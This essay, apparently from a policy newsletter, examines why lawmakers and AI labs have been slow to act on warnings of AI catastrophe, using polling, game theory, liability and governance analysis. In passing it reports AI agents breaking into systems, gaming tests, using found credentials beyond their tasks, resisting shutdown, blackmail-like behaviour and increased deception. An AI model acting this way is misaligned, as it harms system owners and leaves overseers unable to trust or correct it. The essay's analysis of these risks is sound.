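Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Solender made a similar point, noting that in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion of infrastructure spending, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades.

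Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland studied several kinds, including oil spills, in *After Disaster* (1997). Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law and left the state laws in place. The accident had made the deadlock much harder to defend, though it hadn't strengthened either side's argument about overriding state laws.

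The break-in at Hugging Face had some of this effect on Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the rogue agents in their letter, and Jacobs cited them when she announced the SAFE AI outline. But most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. According to Irwin, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the break-in, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. To anyone without her training, it looked like software cheating on a test, and the danger needed an expert to explain it in a way that oil on a beach does not.

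An oil spill can shock legislators into preventing the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Anyone hoping that Congress will learn from accidents therefore has to hope that smaller ones come first and are alarming enough to prompt action. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might be enough, but if lawmakers respond by preventing only that kind of attack, they may still leave the larger danger unaddressed.

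### What voters are worried about

Politicians used to be able to excuse inaction on AI by saying that voters might worry about it but cared more about prices and jobs. That excuse is weaker now. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

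However, legislators can't tell from the answers what to do. The question combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction could have given the same answer. Voters could also call several issues major factors, and the result doesn't show where AI ranked among them. A senator would need that ranking to judge how much floor time AI deserves. Transformer's own poll on the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but it doesn't show how much they care about this compared with other issues either.

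Democrats seem to think AI safety is worth pursuing. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, released a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the contest for majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He named AI safety as one of the party's three priorities for the next two years, along with affordability and accountability. He asked for a plan on the new leader's first day and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement. That idea had come from AI researchers, and three years earlier hardly any senator would have known the term.

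Even so, Hickenlooper's letter brings up young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water before it mentions catastrophe. That order makes political sense, but it also shows how lawmakers could overlook the extinction warning. Congress could pass laws on electricity prices and entry-level jobs and tell voters it had dealt with AI, though neither law would make a model easier to control.

One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special AI committee because it would save their own staff from learning the subject.

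### The fear of losing to China

Johnson's main argument against a moratorium was that "we will lose our edge to China". Trump wrote that China's president had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way. If they are right about China, an American ban on superintelligence could give the lead to a government that the United States trusts even less than its own companies. Sanders said countries must work together on a pause, thereby accepting that one country acting alone would not be enough.

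But most of the bills before Congress were not moratoriums. A law requiring companies to report incidents, or letting officials test a model before its release, would delay an American lab by days or weeks. Requiring OpenAI to keep better records would not give China the lead. Johnson responded to a broad set of safety proposals as if they were all Sanders's bill, the easiest one to reject.

The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could significantly delay American companies if regulators applied them strictly. Its sponsors therefore need a better answer to concerns about China than the sponsors of a reporting law do.

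Fear of China can also make Congress move faster. In 2024, Congress took seven weeks to pass the bill that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Fear of China is therefore more an argument against any law that seems to burden American companies than against technology laws in general.

### Is Congress just slow?

Perhaps none of this is specific to AI. Most bills fail, and Congress can take years to pass the rest. The time it took to pass some other technology laws gives a rough comparison.

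| Law | First introduced | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | 1995 | May 2008 | About 13 years |
| CHIPS and Science Act (semiconductors) | June 2020 | August 2022 | 26 months |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (intimate images, including AI fakes) | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | July 1998 | October 1998 | 3 months |
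| TikTok divestment law | March 2024 | April 2024 | 7 weeks |

The first FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. In early December it was only four months old, and by the standard of the genetics law, that was far too early to say that Congress had failed.

The table includes only laws that passed, so it makes Congress look better than its full record would. In 2022, a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. Preemption was again part of the problem, because California's leaders objected that the bill would weaken their state's protections.

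The most instructive row is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because Cruz and Klobuchar, the senators whose safety talks collapsed in September, wrote it. They had needed just eleven months to pass it. The law requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours when the person shown did not consent. Teenage victims had told Congress about their experiences, the remedy was narrow, few politicians wanted to defend the people posting the pictures, and the law did not affect the companies' main business. A catastrophic-risk bill has no victims to testify for it yet, would regulate an industry's most valuable products, and requires both parties to agree on what happens to state laws.

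General slowness explains the autumn of 2026 well, since hardly any ambitious bill could have passed in the time available, but it doesn't explain the years since the first open letters in 2023 well. Congress had time in those years to pass a modest law on testing or reporting, as several states did. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that Schumer, then Senate majority leader, took up AI in 2023 but made the mistake of doing much of the Senate's work on it behind closed doors.

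### Counting votes for 2027

The sponsors of the current bills will have to reintroduce them in January. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where Cruz's talks stalled. In October she published a framework that called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts.

A Democratic majority won't be enough to pass binding rules. Hickenlooper wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most legislation needs 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least eleven Republicans. Hawley might be one of them, but it would be hard to find ten more for a bill that leaves every state free to add its own rules.

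Trump's signature would be easier to get. He called the danger a hoax on 14 September but signed an accord about it fifteen days later. His administration already reviews new models without a law, so a bill that made this official would limit his discretion without changing his policy. In return for signing, he would probably want the bill to preempt state laws.

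## Why do AI companies keep investing in what they warn about?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, the quarter in which Jacob Coxon resigned. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, called the total a record and calculated that it was 84% higher than a year earlier. The insiders' warnings had almost no visible effect on the companies' spending plans.

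Insiders who warn of catastrophe may be sincere even though their companies keep investing. A company can have strong commercial reasons to continue even when its leaders believe the danger is real, and investors can have sensible reasons to keep funding it.

### Spending and share prices after September

The four companies tell investors how much they expect to spend each year. Fitzgerald's figures for 2026 show that those plans changed little between July and October, when the September warnings came, compared with how much they had grown since January.

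| Company | October forecast for 2026 | Change since July | Change since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Bottom of the range up $5 billion | Up $10–20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Down $5 billion | Up roughly $30 billion |
| All four | $720–740 billion | Top of the range down $5 billion | Up roughly $80–100 billion |

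Microsoft cut its forecast because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Neither change looks like a response to Coxon, but October was early to expect one because companies order chips and buildings long in advance. A decision to slow down would show up more clearly in spending for 2027 and 2028. Most of the public warnings also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power from companies like these.

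Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reported that soaring infrastructure costs were pushing some of Microsoft's rivals towards the capital markets. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' November report "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges". Building a data centre with debt rather than cash makes a later pause harder, because the company still owes interest if the data centre sits idle.

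The Bank of England was worried that AI might not earn enough, not that it might cause deaths. Investors had the same financial worry in October, but earnings results eased it. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, called demand for AI "hot" and the spending on it "monstrous".

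Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares when Coxon resigned, so there is no direct measure of how investors reacted that day. The closest substitute is Anthropic's listing ten weeks later. In September Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Its IPO price valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

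The warnings might explain some of that shortfall, but there are more ordinary explanations. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's standards. Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell about 4% on the news.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though US indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors wanted more shares than they could get, even after two months of headlines about extinction. OpenAI was also preparing a listing, reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but by September its timetable had slipped towards 2027.

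Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Some supplier contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

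If the $750 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $75 billion a year, more than its annual revenue of about $67 billion at the third-quarter rate. The ten-year schedule is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a long halt to growth would be hard to afford. A short halt would be much easier to afford because, by Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing raised another $81 billion.

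### The race as a game between two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, are competing for a market worth $1 trillion. They split it equally if both pause or both race. If only one races, it gets $800 billion and the other gets $200 billion. Racing can also cause a disaster that destroys both labs. The chance is 10% if one lab races, 15% if both do, and zero if neither does.

A lab that races alone can therefore expect 0.9 × $800 billion = $720 billion. The table gives each lab's expected value in billions of dollars, with A's first.

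| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 500, 500 | 180, 720 |
| **A races** | 720, 180 | 425, 425 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (720 against 500) or races (425 against 180). The same is true for B, so both race and each ends up with 425, when each could have had 500 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab would gain by breaking a promise to pause, even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so such a promise is worthless unless somebody outside punishes a lab that races.

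The payoffs so far are for lab leaders who care only about their companies. Suppose instead that they consider a disaster $3,000 billion worse than just losing the company, because other people would be hurt. That lowers every payoff with a 10% chance of disaster by $300 billion and every payoff with a 15% chance by $450 billion.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 500, 500 | −120, 420 |
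| **A races** | 420, −120 | −25, −25 |

Now A would pause if it were sure that B would too (a payoff of 500 rather than 420), but would still race if B were racing (−25 rather than −120). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Getting both labs to pause doesn't require punishment, but each needs reliable evidence that the other has stopped.

With these numbers, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma as long as their leaders value the extra harm at less than $2,200 billion. If a lab's leaders value it at more than $4,900 billion, the lab would pause even if its rival kept racing. Someone who thinks AI might kill eight billion people should value the harm at far more than that. So why don't the most worried leaders stop?

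AI companies may believe that they make the race safer by joining it. Suppose lab B is racing and the chance of disaster is 10%, but lab A thinks joining would lower it to 8%, because A is more careful and might win. Then A should race, and the more it fears disaster, the stronger its reason to do so. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as reasoning this way. The argument is weak because every lab can believe it is more careful than the others, and they can't all be right.

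*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models AI teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams. More surprisingly, it can also rise when the teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a good reason to cut corners. Labs that share information about their progress therefore need an agreement about how to use it.

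It is hard to tell from the labs' statements which game they are in. Axios reported that AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, but the labs would do this in either game, because both prefer a joint pause to a joint race in both tables.

AI companies' actions are more informative than their statements, though the evidence is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A lab that only wanted to be sure its rivals had stopped should welcome audits. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. A company would do this if it had concluded that it would lose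 by stopping alone. But OpenAI has unilaterally stopped training more than once, which neither table predicts for a lab whose rivals are racing.

### Losses that a company doesn't bear

A company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose one is worth V, and its next model would add G to that value if all goes well. There is a chance p of a disaster that destroys the company and costs society L. If the model would bring society a benefit B, then:

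- the company gains from continuing if (1 − p) × G > p × V
- society gains if (1 − p) × B > p × L.

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its listing price. If it keeps investing, it gains $0.5 trillion if there is no disaster and loses its entire value if there is one. With a 10% chance of disaster, its expected gain is (0.9 × $0.5 trillion) − (0.1 × $1.5 trillion), or $0.3 trillion.

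Now suppose society would gain $5 trillion, ten times as much as the company, but the disaster would kill everyone. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, L is $8,000 trillion. At the same 10% risk, society's expected gain is $4.5 trillion and its expected loss is $800 trillion, so the project would be ruinous for society even though it is profitable for the company.

| | Expected result at a 10% risk | Highest risk worth taking |
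|---|---|---|
| Company | $0.3 trillion gain | 25% |
| Society | $795.5 trillion loss | About 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600 |

At any risk between 0.06% and 25%, a company that cared only about its own value would go ahead with something that society should forbid. Their interests differ because the disaster would be so large. If the worst outcome cost society less than $45 trillion, even a 10% chance of it would be worth taking for both the company and society under these assumptions.

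Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which the legal scholar Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Governments often deal with this by requiring insurance, so that careless drivers and owners of dangerous factories pay higher premiums before anything goes wrong. That may not work for AI. As Nolan reported, Anthropic admits in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

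Executives and shareholders would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason for caution that the formula leaves out. The argument therefore fits a disaster that kills mostly other people, such as an engineered pandemic, better than it fits extinction. But even in an extinction, each executive would lose only their own life and perhaps a few people they love, and the other eight billion deaths matter to them only as far as they care about strangers. An executive who thinks rivals would cause the disaster anyway won't expect stopping to save even their own life.

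### Why investors can't bet on extinction

Even if investors thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, AI shares wouldn't necessarily fall by 10%, because sellers would have to put their money somewhere else, and extinction would make that investment worthless too. Suppose that over ten years AI shares would turn $100 into $300 if humanity survives, and government bonds would turn it into $130. A 10% chance of extinction cuts the expected payoffs to $270 and $117. The shares' expected payoff is still 2.3 times that of the bonds, so even a frightened investor who wants to save should buy them.

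Investors would survive a smaller disaster and lose money on their shares in the company that caused it. A lawsuit or a security breach can therefore move a share price more easily than a warning about human extinction.

Extinction should affect the choice between saving and spending, however, and that choice helps to set interest rates. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow (2023) made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*, an essay they later expanded into a paper. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) A standard economic model gives the interest rate after inflation as roughly

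r ≈ ρ + h + γg

where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly people value extra money less as they get richer.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, which raises the rate to 4%. If AI goes well and consumption grows by 10% a year, the rate is 11%. Both prospects raise rates because people save less when they expect to die soon or to become rich. Long-term rates were low when the essay appeared, so the three economists concluded that markets expected neither outcome within about 30 years.

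They also thought that someone who disagreed with the market could profit from it. If rates on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rise from 3% to 4%, its price falls by about 25%. An investor who had borrowed the bond and sold it could then buy it back at the lower price. But this works only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. If they stay calm until the catastrophe, the investor makes nothing despite being right. Borrowing cheaply and spending the money now avoids this problem, but few people can borrow much against their next 30 years of income.

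So interest rates would rise noticeably only if people with a large share of savings feared catastrophe. If people with 5% of all savings believed in the 10% risk and nobody else did, rates would rise by, at a crude estimate, 0.05 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation or government borrowing.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025), the best-known test since then, found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and stay lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect less growth, or thought that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. The number of releases was limited, and other news reached the market in the same weeks, but the result doesn't support the view that investors were quietly becoming afraid.

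Low interest rates and high share prices are weak evidence that AI is safe, though better evidence that most investors don't expect it to kill them soon. Executives may well find this reassuring anyway.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has warned investors about its risks at length. The risk section of its IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, by Axios' count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted an expert who said, "This is not an ordinary technology risk."

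The filing's discussion of catastrophe goes well beyond the much-quoted line about existential risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in it that people inside the company share this concern. The company also describes how misaligned or self-preserving systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". Claude increasingly does Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic also expects that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are.

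Some of the disclosures describe events that have already happened. Mills reported that in one security test, a Claude model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to someone else's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The filing also says that models, including the company's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

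Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mowshowitz read its business plan as centered on recursive self-improvement, with a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Three months earlier, Anthropic had endorsed a letter asking for tools to slow recursive self-improvement.

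Mills called the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of stock market listings, while Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger quite a lot. Both descriptions are fair, since Mills was comparing it with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

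### Who could order a halt

A chief executive can stop a training run in an afternoon, and the board can order it or replace a chief executive who refuses. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith and without a personal conflict of interest. Directors who paused training for safety would therefore face little legal risk, even at an ordinary company, if they could connect the decision to the company's long-term interests.

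The law does much less to make directors stop, though it does require them to watch for the most serious risks in their business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI lab's directors would be wise to have a system for monitoring rogue models. But a board that monitored the danger, discussed it and carried on would probably be safe from such a lawsuit.

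Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation goes further on paper, because its directors have to weigh humanity's long-term benefit against profit. When the company first filed for its listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors had little reason to worry, because the duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, members of the public can't sue to enforce it; only shareholders can, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many Anthropic employees could meet that threshold, but they would probably lose, because the court would ask only whether any person of sound judgement could have approved the decision.

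The more important question is who chooses the directors.

| Who | Power at Anthropic | Could they halt training? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Runs the company | Yes, at once |
| Board | Directs and can replace the chief executive | Yes, by majority vote |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Only by choosing directors who would |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | Not by that vote alone, but some of them also run the company |
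| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the same vote | No |

Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested experts in fields that include AI safety. According to Lichtenberg, the four serving in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may judge a crisis very well, but none of them is known mainly for AI safety. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust probably could not impose a halt that they opposed.

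Public shareholders couldn't prevent a halt that the founders wanted. According to the filing, they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". This weakens the common explanation that investor pressure keeps the company going. Mills noted critics' fear that pressure from public investors will clash with safety, but these investors can't remove anyone. They can only sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to attract staff with shares. That pressure is real, but founders who thought the alternative was extinction could accept it. At OpenAI, the power to stop likewise belongs to its executives and to a board that its nonprofit foundation controls.

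### When OpenAI did stop

OpenAI used that power several times in 2026. It paused part of its model development in July after the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan partly credited the employees' July letter for this.

The July pause didn't last. On 28 August, a few days before releasing GPT-6 Astra as its best public model, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful one. It told reporters about the new training run on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, while announcing a mathematical breakthrough.

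On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, the agents had found developer keys for reaching government data. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they had reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The August run was probably among those it stopped. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again.

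Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its limits to finish a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one making this decision.

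The cancellation was a small sacrifice. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade. The company's announcement, "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol", reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI had refused to let alignment get worse, but it had not solved the problem.

These warnings changed OpenAI's plans when four years of open letters hadn't. Each was about a particular model or agent that the company owned, and the evidence came from its own tests or from systems its agents had entered. Executives could respond without anyone's permission, and responding set the company back weeks but didn't require it to give up its business. The risks were also to OpenAI itself, so in the formula they were risks to V as well as to L. Few customers want an assistant that deceives them, and no company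 wants to explain to the government why its software was looking for a way into a federal website.

Coxon and the signatories of the open letters were worried mostly about L. Because of a danger that no test has yet measured, they asked companies to give up, or at least delay, what investors were paying for. Their warnings may have made OpenAI quicker to act in September, since it was under heavy pressure from lawmakers and experts by then. But the pause came 17 days after Coxon's post and a few hours after the company disclosed the incidents.

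### A proposal for agreed limits

If one lab pauses, its rivals have time to catch up. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's November report "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get".

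Such a limit would suit labs in an assurance game, as long as each could check the others' progress. Altman and Brockman suggested using Jakub Pachocki's text-prediction score, called perplexity. If a model gives the correct next word a 25% chance every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum score.

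Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores and offering to collaborate. But he objected that labs test on different private data and can improve a model in ways the score misses. These are serious problems for an agreement between rivals, because a lab could technically keep its promise and still race. Kaplan also expected such a limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model in ways the score misses.

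The usual alternative is to measure the computing power used to train a model, which has a similar problem. Biden's executive order and the California bill that Newsom vetoed both used 10^26 operations as a threshold for models powerful enough to worry about. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

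The labs may also need a government's help to agree on a joint limit on capability. American antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors promise to hold back their products, and such a limit could look like one, however good the reason. Officials could remove that obstacle and punish any lab that cheated, which would also solve the labs' prisoner's dilemma, if they face one. But when OpenAI paused in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

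## Could it be right not to act on the warnings?

President Trump may have been right to refuse to put on the brakes. People who sincerely warn of a danger can be mistaken, and people who are right about it can still propose a remedy that makes things worse. Sceptics of the AI warnings make four claims:

- The risk of extinction is very small.
- The evidence is too weak to guide policy.
- The warnings serve the companies, by raising their valuations or inviting rules that favour the largest firms.
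- The proposed remedies would do more harm than good.

Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Let p be the probability of a disaster and L the loss it would cause. Let C be the cost of acting, and r the share of the risk that acting would remove. Acting costs C whether or not the disaster was ever coming, and it lowers the expected loss by r × p × L. It is therefore worthwhile when

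p > C / (r × L)

In January 1976 a new flu strain, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, made twelve American soldiers ill, and one died. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at an expected cost of $135 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its cost as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above 135 / (0.5 × 3,900), or about 7%.

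The pandemic never came, but Ford's decision could still have been right when he made it. The programme reached only 40 million of 200 million Americans before officials suspended it over a possible link to a rare neurological disease, and lawsuits raised its total cost to roughly $225 million. If vaccinating a fifth of the population could prevent only a tenth of the loss, the programme was worthwhile only if the chance of a pandemic was at least 58%. It had looked like a reasonable bet on paper, and it became a poor one mainly because r, the share of the loss it could prevent, fell.

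Some sceptics dispute p because they think extinction is very unlikely. Others expect a remedy to fail or backfire. Their objection is about r and C, so they could be right even if p is high.

### Why the risk might be very small

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They noted that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, overhunting it or changing its environment, and argued that AI does none of these. AI also depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at each stage.

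This is a good argument against sudden extinction, but a system that needs people could still control them, as farmers control the cattle they depend on. The argument also doesn't cover a person who uses AI to design a deadly virus.

Chances to intervene only help if someone is watching and has the power to act. The public learned of the hijacked German website months late, so anyone who relies on people noticing trouble in time should want companies to report it promptly. The danger may also be closer than it looked in 2023. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

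In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human help. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't yet assemble them into a cell that sustains itself. Similarly, AI can improve parts of its own software, but Klainerman sees no sign that these improvements produce a self-sustaining process. He accepts that many of AI's recent mathematical proofs are correct, but thinks great advances need new concepts, and asks what measurable goal could have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution.

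Even if Klainerman is right about scientific revolutions, a machine can be dangerous without starting one. Breaking into computers takes skill and persistence, which AI agents already have. He also says it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, because such predictions claim too much certainty. That is a fair criticism of some people, but Evan Hubinger, who put the chance above 10%, also allowed a substantial chance of survival.

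### What AI researchers estimate

The most useful survey of expert opinion is from 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15%.

In response to one version of a question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that nine in ten answers fell between 0% and 70%. The other versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%.

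AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The 2023 answers predate the past three years of progress and all of the break-ins. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That doesn't provide an updated p, because people can want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction.

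Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's median estimate of the risk would be too high. The far higher estimates from the self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* show that results depend on who answers.

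AI Impacts has a good reply. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents didn't reply because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the existing replies, which is still 5%.

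A more serious weakness is that people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting what it will do. Kauk notes that estimates of this risk differ roughly tenfold between subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Individual experts differ far more from one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

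Kauk also put the survey question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence, because the models learned from what people have written, probably including the survey results.

### Is the evidence too weak to guide policy?

Richards and colleagues argued that the unknowns grow so fast as people look further ahead that planning around distant forecasts is impractical. Four days after Jacob Coxon's post, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies, wrote in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios mostly express fear and don't help anyone find realistic policies.

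Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more careful in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they think most tests of it measure the wrong thing because they use tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI has improved fast on those tasks, but open-ended research is much messier. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

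This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace a whole research team. It is weaker evidence that AI can't improve itself, because a lot of AI research is easy to check. A change to the training method can be tested by seeing whether the model scores better, so an AI that wrote terrible papers could still find many improvements.

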